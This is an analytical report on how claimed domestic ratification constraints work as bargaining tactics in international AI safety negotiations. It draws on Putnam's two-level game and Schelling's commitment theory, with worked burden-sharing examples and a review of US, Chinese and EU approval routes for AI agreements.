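# Claimed domestic constraints and strategic delegation in AI safety negotiations

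## Negotiators, ratifiers and the agreements each side can accept

A domestic constraint is a limit on what a government can agree to abroad because people at home would block the deal. Negotiators usually claim such a limit by saying some version of "I could never get it accepted at home". The political scientist Putnam (1988) uses this wording in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the article that gave the subject its standard model. He also quotes a British diplomat who called such complaints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". The difficulty is that negotiators have the same reason to make the complaint whether or not they face a hostile legislature.

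The problem now arises in AI because governments have begun to ask one another for safety commitments, which are promises to accept limits, testing, inspection or incident reporting for advanced AI. A government that hesitates can cite its legislature, its industry or hawkish officials as the reason.

Congress influenced the American position in the talks on the first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews, reports that American officials, who took part as observers, wanted to avoid getting ahead of policymaking at home. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could use only existing legal powers, such as executive orders. The Americans therefore pushed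 for a treaty that covered only public uses of AI. In January 2024 they and several allies threatened not to sign if it applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. They would accept a clause that covered companies only if their state opted them in, while the European Union preferred one that covered companies unless their state opted them out.

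In November 2023, during the European Union's bargaining over its AI Act, Germany, France and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run, and asked that the providers regulate themselves (Fortune, 2023). France and Germany argued that home-grown firms such as the French startup Mistral would suffer, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Firms do not vote on laws or treaties, but a government may treat their consent as necessary if it expects them to leave, shrink or campaign against it.

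A negotiator who appeals to hawkish colleagues presents himself as the reasonable one and tells the other side to settle now, because whoever replaces him will be worse. Putnam takes this pattern from a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing. In an AI negotiation, the hawks could be defence or intelligence officials who think any limit on their own country's models helps a rival.

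### The two-level game

Putnam built his model around the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product and the United States agreed to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. He concluded that the governments would very probably not have made these changes without the summit, and that they could make them only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the change for domestic reasons. An explanation of the agreement therefore has to include both the bargaining between the states and the politics within them.

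In the two-level game, each national leader negotiates with foreign counterparts at an international table and with party figures, legislators, spokespeople for agencies and interest groups, and the leader's own advisers at a domestic table. A concession that makes sense at one table can be ruinous at the other, but the leader has to settle on a single policy that people at both tables will accept.

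Putnam divides negotiation into bargaining between the negotiators (Level I) and the decision at home on whether to ratify the result (Level II). He admits that real talks do not run in this order. Negotiators consult at home before they travel, and the expectation of a refusal can end talks without a vote. For example, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured an arms-for-hostages deal, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as the public learned of them.

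Ratification in this sense covers any domestic decision that a deal needs before it can take effect, and a ratifier is anyone whose consent the deal needs in practice. The obvious example is the United States Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. Putnam's other examples include labour unions in a debtor country, which can wreck an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate, and the Japanese military, which had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The definition does not require democracy, so the model applies to China as well as to the United States.

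The model's one formal rule is that both sides must ratify the identical text. Ratifiers can therefore only approve or reject it, and an amendment counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts it too. As a result, ratifiers compare the deal with having no deal, rather than with a better deal. A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that its ratifiers would approve in such a yes-or-no decision.

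Larger win-sets make agreement more likely, because a deal has to lie inside both countries' win-sets and large ones are more likely to overlap. Before the Falklands war, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but each was rejected in London or Buenos Aires for domestic reasons. But a negotiator with a large win-set can give way on many points, and a counterpart who knows this will push for concessions, so a small win-set can bring better terms. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. Later writers call the idea that a small win-set can help a negotiator the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Putnam credits with it. Schelling treated a visible inability to concede as a source of bargaining power.

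A two-thirds ratification rule makes a win-set smaller, while strong party discipline and a government's independence from domestic pressure make it larger. Because of this independence, diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can sign agreements more easily than those from a democracy, but they are less likely to be believed when they say domestic opposition limits what they can accept. Ratifiers also approve fewer deals when they have less to lose if the talks fail.

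Putnam's framework also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its word but breaks it because it expects to gain. In involuntary defection, a negotiator promises in good faith but the ratifiers refuse. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress would not pass the change. The two kinds of defection can look alike from outside, and a government that has chosen to break its word has an incentive to blame its legislature.

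The AI convention carries a risk of involuntary defection. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* describes Senate ratification of any major new human rights treaty as difficult to imagine. If that is right, the concessions on private companies met American negotiators' objections but did not remove the harder obstacle of Senate ratification.

### Dividing a burden of 100 units

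A small example shows how the two propositions fit together. States A and B want to divide 100 units of safety burden, which might include testing models, admitting inspectors and forgoing some development. Let *x* be A's share, so that B carries 100 − *x*. Each government would rather have no deal than bear more than 70, so A accepts an *x* of at most 70 and B accepts an *x* of at least 30. Any *x* between 30 and 70 leaves both better off than no deal. A gains 70 − *x* and B gains *x* − 30, for a total of 40. If the two governments negotiate alone, they settle on 50 and gain 20 each.

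Now suppose A has a legislature that rejects any burden above a cap. Assume also that any deal the legislature would reject moves to the nearest point it would ratify, provided B can still accept that point.

| Cap set by A's legislature | Burden on A | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 45 | 45 | 25 | 15 |
| 25 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

A cap of 60 changes nothing, because the legislature would have approved 50 anyway. A cap of 45 saves A five units and takes them from B. A cap of 25 is below B's minimum of 30, so there is no deal and the two sides lose the whole 40 units of gain. The best cap for A would be exactly 30, which would give it the entire gain, but a cap one unit lower would rule out a deal. A government that does not know B's exact limit therefore runs a greater risk of deadlock as it lowers its cap. Putnam shows the same sequence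 in a diagram. When a side shrinks its win-set, the range of possible deals first moves in its favour, and a further cut produces deadlock.

The result for the cap of 60 depends on the assumption about where the deal moves. One justification for that assumption is John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, here (70 − *x*)(*x* − 30). The product is largest at 50, or at the cap if the cap is between 30 and 50. If the negotiators instead always split the remaining range in half, they would agree on 45 under a cap of 60, so even a loose cap would help A.

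Most formal models are consistent with the table. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys observes that in nearly all of them a ratifier matters only if it prefers the status quo to the deal the negotiators would otherwise have struck. He objects that this assumes ratifiers only ever receive a final offer. A legislature that expects talks to reopen after a refusal might reject an acceptable burden of 50 in the hope of getting 45. Humphreys also cautions that a small win-set can exclude outcomes that are good for the negotiator as well as bad ones. That cannot happen in the example, where A's legislature objects only to burdens that are too heavy, but it could happen in a negotiation over several issues.

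### Genuine, feigned and chosen constraints

Suppose that A's envoy tells B that the legislature will accept nothing above 45. Three different situations could lie behind the statement.

- **A genuine constraint** is a limit that would block the deal whatever the negotiator personally wanted. The legislature really would vote down 46.
- **A feigned constraint** is a limit that a negotiator cites although the deal could win approval at home. The legislature would have ratified 50, or even 60.
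- **A chosen constraint** is a limit that now binds but that the government created or kept in order to bargain harder. The legislature would vote down 46 because A's government asked it last year to write 45 into law.

A negotiator who cites a limit to force the other side to move is using what Schelling called a commitment tactic. A government can choose to create such a limit by law or by other means, such as appointing an envoy who is tougher than the government itself.

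All three differ from personal reluctance. At Bonn the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant to the end while privately favouring the stimulus. But he did face real opposition from his finance ministry, his coalition partner and the central bank, and Putnam thinks that without the summit Schmidt would have found the policy difficult and perhaps impossible to enact. In 1919, by contrast, the obstacle was Woodrow Wilson himself. On the evidence Putnam cites, perhaps 80 percent of the Senate and of the public would have supported the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could accept but Wilson refused. A chief negotiator thus has a veto of his own, and the range of possible deals can be much narrower than the overlap between the two win-sets.

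Ratifiers can also want a deal more than the negotiator does. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues have called on President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on guardrails for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Their appeal shows that the Senate is not uniformly hawkish, but 17 senators are far fewer than the 67 needed to approve a treaty, so it doesn't show that one would pass.

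B's best response depends on whether the envoy's claim is true. If B accepts 45, it gains 15 for certain. If it holds out for 50, it gains 20 when the claim is false and the envoy gives way, and nothing when the claim is true. Holding out is better only if B thinks the claim is less than 25 percent likely to be true. If the envoy had claimed a cap of 35, accepting would gain B only 5, and holding out would be worthwhile unless the claim were at least 75 percent likely to be true. An envoy who lies is therefore safer claiming a cap that leaves B a larger gain. These figures assume that a refusal ends the talks for good. If talks can resume, B can risk testing the claim first.

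The remedies also differ. If the constraint is genuine, B can offer something that wins over the ratifiers. Putnam stresses that such an offer should go to those who are close to changing their minds, since its total value to the country has little effect on the vote. In the International Monetary Fund's 1977 negotiations with Italy, its negotiator consulted the unions and the parties of the left directly and reshaped the proposal around long-term investment. If the constraint is feigned, such an offer is wasted because the ratifiers would have approved the agreement without it. If the constraint is chosen, holding out today fails just as it would against a genuine one. But A's government made the cap and may be able to remove it, and if B concedes, A has a reason to arrive with another cap next time.

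B seldom has good information on any of this. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in one another's capitals, and each side in a negotiation has an incentive to make its own win-set look smaller than it is. But if B believes that A's legislature is very hostile, it will also doubt that A can deliver what it signs, and will ask for more in compensation. A negotiator would most like the other side to believe that the deal on the table is certain to pass and that anything slightly less favourable is certain to fail, which Putnam calls a "kinky" win-set. Before the Bonn summit, for example, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to tell Schmidt that Congress would not stand for immediate decontrol of oil prices, but that decontrol by 1981 was possible.

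### Constraints and beliefs about risk

A government can reject a safety commitment because it thinks the danger is small, which is a claim about AI that can be tested against models, experiments and forecasts. If it says instead that its legislature would reject the commitment, the claim is about votes, laws and coalitions, and it can be true even if the legislators are badly mistaken about the technology. Beliefs about risk still affect what a legislature will ratify. Ratifiers who expect little harm from unregulated AI see little need for an agreement, so their win-set is small, and alarming new evidence could raise A's cap from 45 to 60 without any change in the voting rules. The distinction matters to B in preparing for the next meeting, because better evidence about risk may move a sceptical legislature but will not change a cap that the envoy invented.

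Public descriptions of AI diplomacy often do not distinguish unwillingness from inability. Chatham House, the London policy institute, writes that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present. The reason given for the United States is a preference, while the reason given for China is worded as a constraint. Chatham House does not name a ratifier in China who would refuse, however, so this report treats the constraint as a claim to be tested.

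Little or no published research appears to apply two-level games to AI agreements. The existing literature mostly covers what a treaty should contain and which states should join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for multilateral and bilateral treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft under which the United States and China would be the first members of a governing council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers treating the most important nations as rational actors with measurable beliefs about the risks and benefits of AI. Putnam argued against this assumption that each state is a single actor. Evidence about ratifiers in AI talks has to come from accounts of particular negotiations, such as Hoxtell's, and evidence on whether a constraint helps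 the side that claims it has to come from older fields such as trade.

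## The case that domestic constraints are real

Legislatures sometimes reject agreements their own governments have made abroad, which is the main reason to take a negotiator's warning about domestic constraints seriously. A counterpart who wrongly treats such a warning as a bluff may not discover the mistake during the talks. In the earlier example, if A's legislature really has a cap of 45 and B insists on 50, an envoy who badly wants an agreement may sign anyway and hope the legislature approves it. The legislature then votes the deal down, and B gains nothing.

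### Promises that failed at home

The standard example from trade is the American Selling Price, a customs rule that Congress kept after the Kennedy Round ended in 1967. Under this rule, the United States calculated the duty on certain imported chemicals from the price of the competing American product, which was usually higher than the import's.

What happened next is better evidence of a genuine constraint than the refusal alone. Putnam recounts that, to reassure America's trading partners, a 1974 trade act guaranteed later trade agreements a yes-or-no vote, so that Congress could no longer approve a deal piece by piece. To satisfy Congress, the new system also set up committees through which industries could follow the talks and see the consequences of their own demands. If American governments had only been using Congress as an excuse, they would have had little reason to give the excuse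 up.

Putnam's other cases are less detailed. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not carry out a promise he had made to President Nixon during a dispute over textiles between 1969 and 1971. In the mid-1980s, the Germans doubted that the Reagan administration could get a cut in the budget deficit through the American political system, however sincere the president was, and this doubt held back economic coordination among the Western powers. Putnam chose these cases to illustrate a model, so they show that negotiators can be unable to deliver what they promise, but not how often.

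If B doubts that A will ratify, A also has to offer more, because, as Putnam argues, B wants compensation for the risk. With a burden of 50 on A, B gains 20. If B puts the chance of ratification at 80 percent, its expected gain is only 16, and A would have to accept a burden of 55 to bring it back to 20. But a heavier burden is harder to ratify, so the extra concession increases the doubt. B's position is worse if it has to act first. After the Bonn summit, Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before President Carter acted on oil prices. If B would lose 10 units by acting on a promise that A then failed to keep, its expected gain from the original deal falls to 14.

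B could try to work out what A's legislature will accept. Snyder and Diesing, whose study of international crises Putnam draws on, found that governments seldom attempted this and did "pretty miserably" when they tried. In half of the crises they studied, the top decision-makers were not united, so outsiders had no single position to identify. Putnam thinks governments do no better in ordinary times. This is a good reason not to dismiss or accept a claimed constraint with confidence, because a government that misreads its counterpart's politics will fail to recognize both true and false claims.

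### Four American routes to approval

An American negotiator depends on Congress more for some legal forms of agreement than for others. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes the main forms. The table compares the four that matter most for AI.

| Form | Who must approve it | Can it put new duties on private AI developers without a further statute? |
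|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two thirds of the Senate | Yes, but only through terms that courts can apply directly |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and both houses, by ordinary legislation | Yes, if the approving statute contains the duties |
| Sole executive agreement | President | Only as far as existing law or the president's own powers allow |
| Non-binding commitment | President | No |

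A treaty is the hardest kind of agreement to approve, since 34 of the 100 senators can block it. Senators can also attach conditions to their consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. If the Senate changes the text, the other countries have to agree to the change. Even after ratification, the treaty may not affect a private company. Some treaty terms are self-executing, so American courts can apply them directly, with the same force as a federal statute. Others bind the United States towards other countries but create no duties that a court can enforce until Congress passes a law. A clause that requires each government to prohibit something is probably not self-executing, because the government still has to write the prohibition.

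In a congressional-executive agreement, Congress authorises or approves the deal through an ordinary statute. The United States used this route to join the North American Free Trade Agreement and, in arms control, for the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons, a five-year stopgap. The statute needs a majority in both the House and the Senate rather than the votes of 67 senators, although the Senate's rules on ending debate often raise the practical requirement there to 60. For an AI agreement that regulates companies, this may be the easier of the two binding routes through Congress, because Congress can approve the deal and write the rules for developers in the same act. A treaty that is not self-executing needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and then a statute from both houses.

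A sole executive agreement rests on the president's constitutional powers, such as the power to settle financial claims against foreign governments. More recently, presidents have also concluded agreements on the ground that existing statutes already let them carry out the terms. The Obama administration used this argument for an agreement on counterfeit goods and made similar ones for the Paris climate agreement. The argument works only if the agreement requires no change in domestic law. A president could therefore promise to limit the government's own use of AI or to apply export controls in a certain way. A promise to test every advanced private model would be harder to justify this way. The American executive order of June 2026 begins to build a classified process for evaluating the cyber capabilities of models, but the process is voluntary, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap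 for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Under that order alone, the United States could promise tests only for models whose developers cooperate.

A non-binding commitment changes no law, though it can carry political weight, as the 1975 Helsinki Accords did. It is enough for a hotline, a joint statement of principles or an exchange of information that the government already holds.

### The superintelligence draft as a test case

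*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full treaty text, so readers can check its duties one by one. Most of the important duties fall on private companies, and most of those would require legislation in the United States.

The central duty is a ban on training any AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, which each government must also enforce on anyone under its jurisdiction. To train a model with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a developer would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. A president probably could not give Chinese officials a veto over an American company's work without an act of Congress.

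Each country would also have to find, within 120 days, every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared and monitored facility. The notes to this article cite two American precedents: the 1998 act that carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the amendments to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. In both cases Congress had to legislate after the United States had ratified the treaty. The notes also suggest that the government could take private property for public purposes. The Constitution requires compensation for this, and Congress would have to provide the money.

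The draft forbids research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as funding, teaching or publishing such research. It explicitly requires each country to enact or amend statutes as necessary to punish violations. The US executive branch already has some tools, including controls on sharing sensitive technology with foreign nationals and a 1951 law that allows the government to keep certain inventions secret. But a vote in Congress might not be enough to secure the ban on publishing, because the courts could also act as a ratifier. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the First Amendment. A 1979 case could have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

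Other articles would require changes to employment, contract and immigration law. Governments would have to protect whistleblowers from dismissal, treat confidentiality agreements as void where they prevent reporting, and offer asylum to foreign informants.

Some duties need little or no new law. The United States could monitor other countries with its own satellites, share intelligence, answer another member's questions about compliance and sit on the governing council. It already restricts exports of AI chips to dozens of countries, so it could probably apply much of the ban on sales to non-members under existing controls.

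The draft has no article on ratification or entry into force, although several deadlines run from the date the agreement enters into force. It therefore leaves open which American approval route would apply. Senators would be cautious whichever route a president chose, because amendments take effect once the members of the governing council agree, without going back to national legislatures. The Senate could attach a condition to its consent. It did something similar when it approved the expansion of NATO and declared that it would not support further expansion unless the president consulted it.

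The draft also outlines a gradual path to the full agreement, with later steps depending more on Congress. The first steps include a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and secure lines of communication, which a US president could approve alone. Advance notice of large training runs comes next, and the government would need either companies' cooperation or the power to demand information from them. The training ban and chip monitoring come later still, and a claim about Congress is strongest for these steps. B can learn from the law whose consent A needs, but this does not prove that Congress would refuse, so B still has to find out how it would vote.

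### China and the European Union

China's constitution gives the power to ratify treaties and important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature. Because the Communist Party leadership controls that body, the consent that matters probably comes earlier, from the agencies that would have to carry out the agreement. Asia Society's list of those with a stake in an AI deal includes the internet regulator, the state planning commission, the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security, and the military. Asia Society also notes that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. This gap could lead to involuntary defection even if no agency objected, because China couldn't keep a promise to test models if nobody had the power to test them. The list is weaker evidence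 of a veto, since it identifies agencies that could obstruct an agreement but doesn't show that any of them has done so.

In the European Union, a decision may need approval at several levels. Putnam's example is a change to the common farm policy under the rules of the 1980s, which needed the unanimous agreement of the member governments. Each government then had to win support at home, and a coalition government might also need the consent of each of its parties. Today the Council, where the member governments sit, can approve most international agreements by a qualified majority. The European Parliament must also consent if it normally legislates on the subject. An agreement that covers powers the member states have kept for themselves may also need ratification in every member state. National security is one of those powers, so an agreement that covered military AI would be much harder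 to approve than one about commercial models.

The European Union could deliver modest international commitments, such as testing and reporting, with less new legislation than the United States would need. Its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. A ban on large training runs would still require a new EU law.

### Can a president avoid the Senate?

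The main objection to the case for real constraints is that the American president often chooses an agreement's legal form. Commentators cited by Mulligan estimate that more than 90 percent of American international agreements are executive agreements of some kind. No court has specified which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties, and when opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement sought a ruling, a federal appeals court held that the question was a political one that judges could not decide. Carter also acted without Congress to carry out his promise at Bonn. Opponents in Congress had blocked the decontrol of oil prices under three presidents, but in April 1979 Carter began it by administrative action.

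If a negotiator says only that 67 senators would never agree, B can reasonably ask why the agreement has to be a treaty.

The president's choice has limits, though. Under federal law, as published by GovInfo, no act authorises an agreement that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless the agreement is a treaty or Congress passes further legislation. An agreement on testing commercial models would probably fall outside this rule, but the superintelligence draft might well fall under it because its limits would also apply to military data centres. The Senate has also declared, when consenting to arms control treaties, that it would consider agreements of this kind only as treaties. The State Department's criteria for choosing a form include past practice, the preference of Congress and whether the agreement can take effect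 without new legislation.

Congress can also intervene when the president chooses a non-binding form. Before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it passed a law requiring the administration to submit any commitment, binding or not, so that Congress could vote on whether to disapprove. More importantly, a president who signs an executive agreement instead of a treaty avoids the two-thirds Senate vote but still needs a statute to impose any duty on developers that existing law does not support. For a training ban, the objection therefore refutes the claim that 67 senators must consent, but not the claim that Congress must legislate.

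An agreement that bypasses Congress is also easier to abandon when power changes hands. The Iran deal took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew in 2018 under a new president who thought its restrictions were too weak. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) records that Iran at first continued to comply, then reduced its compliance as the United States reimposed sanctions. Senator Ed Markey raised the same concern about AI in November 2023, saying that the United States needed laws because nothing President Xi told President Biden would be "binding on the next two presidents" (The Washington Times, 2023).

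When a counterpart values an offer, it has to allow for the risk that the deal will lapse. If B's 20 units of gain would arrive evenly over ten years, a deal that lapses after four gives it only 8. The loss could be greater in AI, because B cannot take back some of what it gives up. If B discloses where its data centres are, for example, the other side keeps that information even if the deal lapses.

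Senate approval reduces this risk but does not remove it. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations. The superintelligence draft would let a country withdraw with 12 months' notice. A domestic statute may last longer than either kind of agreement. If Congress had required developers to test their models, they would still have to do so after a president left the agreement, unless Congress repealed the law. A president who bypasses Congress can offer B a quicker deal, but B needs Congress if it wants one that will outlast the president.

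## The case that claimed constraints are a bargaining tactic

Congress does reject some agreements, so an American negotiator can plausibly blame it even when it would approve the deal. A tactical negotiator can also turn that excuse into a real obstacle. Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why a negotiator would do either.

### Weakness as a source of strength

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studies how two sides divide the gain from a deal, rather than how they find deals that help both. In the burden example, both governments prefer any figure between 30 and 70 to no deal. If both know this, each knows that the other would accept less than it is asking for, so neither has an obvious reason to stop at one figure rather than another. Schelling writes that "weakness is often strength", because the side that can no longer retreat wins. The other side must then choose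 between the deal on offer and no deal.

He illustrates this with a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Because a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, the buyer makes $16,000 his real limit instead of lying about what the house is worth to him. He signs an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying, and he can show the seller the contract.

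The seller can respond by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so the contract may only move the bargaining to someone else. Schelling thinks the tactic works best when the third party is hard to reach or has little reason to concede. In a negotiation between governments, the legislature can be the third party, and the other side can lobby it.

Schelling himself applied the idea to Congress. When American officials are free to set their own position in negotiations over foreign aid or tariffs, their partners may expect them to concede rather than let the talks fail. If a statute fixes the American position, and Congress clearly will not meet in time to change it, the same officials can hold firm. Similarly, union leaders give up their own power to prevent a strike when they persuade their members before a wage negotiation that only an incompetent negotiator would come back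 with less than $2 an hour.

Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it used continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay became the second chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. His examples show that negotiators have a motive to bind themselves, but not how often they do it on purpose. He conceded that an observer can seldom tell calculated use of the tactic from instinctive or accidental use.

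### What the tactic requires

A commitment has no effect on a counterpart who does not know about it or understand it. It also has to be hard to undo, and Schelling warns that even the negotiator who makes it may not know how strong it is. Both sides may be able to use the tactic, though seldom equally well, since public opinion can bind democratic and totalitarian governments to different degrees.

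The main danger is deadlock. A government can commit itself to a position that the other side cannot accept, as A did with its cap of 25. Two governments can also commit themselves at the same time. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, where a signed offer binds the sender before the other side has read it. If the buyer signs at $16,000 and the seller at $19,000, there is no sale, even though both would have preferred one.

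Commitments to an exact number are hard to believe. Schelling asks why a union that insists on $2.07½ an hour would not take $2.02¼, and suggests that a principle or a round number is easier to hold to. Putnam makes a similar point about the claim that a deal will pass but a slightly less favourable one will not. Such a claim is more credible if it rests on a prominent figure such as an equal split, which is also easier to defend at home. By this reasoning, B should find a cap of 50 easier to believe than a cap of 47. In an AI negotiation, "no foreign inspectors in our data centres" would be a firmer position than a limit on the number of their visits.

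Overstating a constraint has drawbacks even when the other side believes it. B will want compensation for the risk that A cannot deliver, and Putnam notes that B has an incentive to exaggerate its doubts about this. Misleading the other side also makes it harder to find a package that suits both governments, because each needs to know what the other's ratifiers care about.

### Why a bare claim carries no information

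Now suppose A's envoy says, without evidence, that the legislature will accept no burden above 45. B believes the cap exists with probability *p*. If there is no cap, A will accept any burden up to 70. B makes one final demand, and the talks end if A rejects it.

B has only two sensible demands. Both kinds of A would accept 45, which earns B 15 units for certain. Only an A with no cap would accept 70, which earns B 40 with probability 1 − *p*. A demand between the two carries the same risk as 70 and earns less. B should therefore demand 70 whenever

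40(1 − *p*) > 15, which means *p* < 0.625.

| B's estimate that the cap is real | Expected gain from demanding 70 | Gain from demanding 45 | B's demand | Chance that talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 15 | 70 | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 15 | 70 | 50% |
| 60% | 16 | 15 | 70 | 60% |
| 65% | 14 | 15 | 45 | 0% |
| 80% | 8 | 15 | 45 | 0% |

The envoy's statement cannot help B choose. Whether or not A has a real cap, it wants B to demand 45, which gives it a gain of 25. A demand of 70 would give A nothing, because the talks would break down if the cap were real and the deal would leave A no gain if it were not. A therefore claims a cap in both cases, and after hearing the claim B still puts the probability at *p*. If only governments with real caps claimed to have one, B would believe them, and the others would start making the same claim. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk,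 because lying carries no added penalty.

Talks fail only when the government is telling the truth. When *p* is 0.6, B demands 70 even though the cap is more likely than not to exist, and the talks collapse whenever it does. A deal at 45 would have given the two sides a combined gain of 40 units. Above the threshold, by contrast, a government with no cap gets 25 units because B has found enough other claims credible.

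The threshold was only 25 percent in the earlier example, where B could hope for at most 50 by holding out, but here B can hope for 70. B has more reason to test the claim when its bargaining position without the cap is stronger.

Testing is less risky for B if talks can resume after a refusal, but an A with no cap would then have a reason to refuse the first demand and wait. Some of what a negotiator says about home politics can still be informative. If B is equally willing to accept inspectors or reporting rules, A's envoy gains nothing by lying about which of the two legislators dislike more. B can trust the envoy more about which terms would cause trouble than about how much the legislature will accept.

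### How a public pledge turns talk into commitment

A government can make its claim more believable by arranging to lose something if the claim turns out to be false. Suppose A's leader promises voters not to accept a burden above 45, and would lose *k* units of support by breaking the promise. The leader will accept a higher burden only if A's gain from the deal is at least *k*. The highest burden B can obtain is therefore 70 − *k*, which gives B a gain of 40 − *k*.

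If *k* is 10, B demands 60 and the leader accepts. The country carries 10 units less than it would have without the pledge, but the leader loses 10 units of political support. Once *k* is above 25, B does better by demanding 45. So the penalty must exceed what A gains from a deal at the promised figure. Schelling's house buyer meets the same condition, since he would forfeit $5,000 by paying more and would gain only $4,000 by buying at $16,000.

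B no longer needs to know whether the original claim was true. If the legislature already had a cap of 45, A gave up nothing by making the pledge. If it did not, A's leader has now chosen to make a feigned limit binding.

The weak point is *k*, which depends on the voters. Park (2019), in *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining*, notes that scholars of public commitments usually assume citizens dislike broken promises and always punish a leader who breaks one. She instead models when citizens would punish the leader. If voters like the final deal, or never cared about the promise, *k* may be close to zero, and the pledge is then little more credible than the envoy's word.

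Voters also have to be able to see that the leader has given way, so Schelling points out that both the opening position and the final terms must be public. This could be a serious limitation in AI negotiations, because a government might promise never to reveal the location of certain data centres and then disclose it in a confidential annex without voters knowing. Vague wording also weakens a pledge. A leader who has promised to accept only "proportionate" testing can describe almost any outcome as proportionate. Schelling suggests that the other side should sometimes help find such a description so that the leader can retreat without embarrassment.

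A public pledge can place a real constraint on negotiators, but they can sometimes escape it by changing what the talks are about. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) cites an account of talks between Canada and the United States from 1985 to 1988. Canada had publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters of its Arctic archipelago, and Canadians came to see the issue as a challenge to that sovereignty, which left their negotiators little room to compromise. In a later round, the negotiators avoided the question of sovereignty and could then retreat from their earlier demand.

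Pledges can also outlast their usefulness. Putnam warns that when a leader rallies supporters behind a hard position, their views may change permanently, so that they later reject a compromise the leader wants.

### When both sides make pledges

The political scientists Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar modeled this problem in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005). In their model, each negotiator can announce a public demand before the two exchange offers, and a negotiator who settles for less than that demand is hurt politically at home. A negotiator who can make a pledge that would be politically damaging to break gains leverage. But if both would be hurt about equally, both make high demands that cannot all be met, and both end up worse off than if neither had made a public demand.

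The burden example can reproduce this result. In this version, each leader either stays silent or makes one pledge. A's leader can pledge that A will bear no more than 45, and B's leader can pledge that A will bear at least 55. Each unit of retreat from a pledge reduces the leader's payoff by 0.8 units. As before, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and they settle where the product of their gains, net of these losses, is largest.

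| | B's leader makes no pledge | B's leader makes a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **A's leader makes no pledge** | A gains 20, B gains 20 | A gains 15, B gains 25 |
| **A's leader makes a pledge** | A gains 25, B gains 15 | A gains 16, B gains 16 |

Each leader does better by making the pledge, whatever the other does. So both make one, settle at 50 as they would have without the pledges, and lose four units each for backing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The countries carry the same burdens as before, so the loss in this version is purely political. It could still deter a leader from negotiating.

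The outcome can be worse when the alternative to a deal is fighting. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009), a later article by the same two political scientists, war becomes possible once both sides use public commitments for leverage. The article also suggests that a government may call the thing in dispute indivisible simply to extract a large concession, and that compromise can still be possible after it makes that claim.

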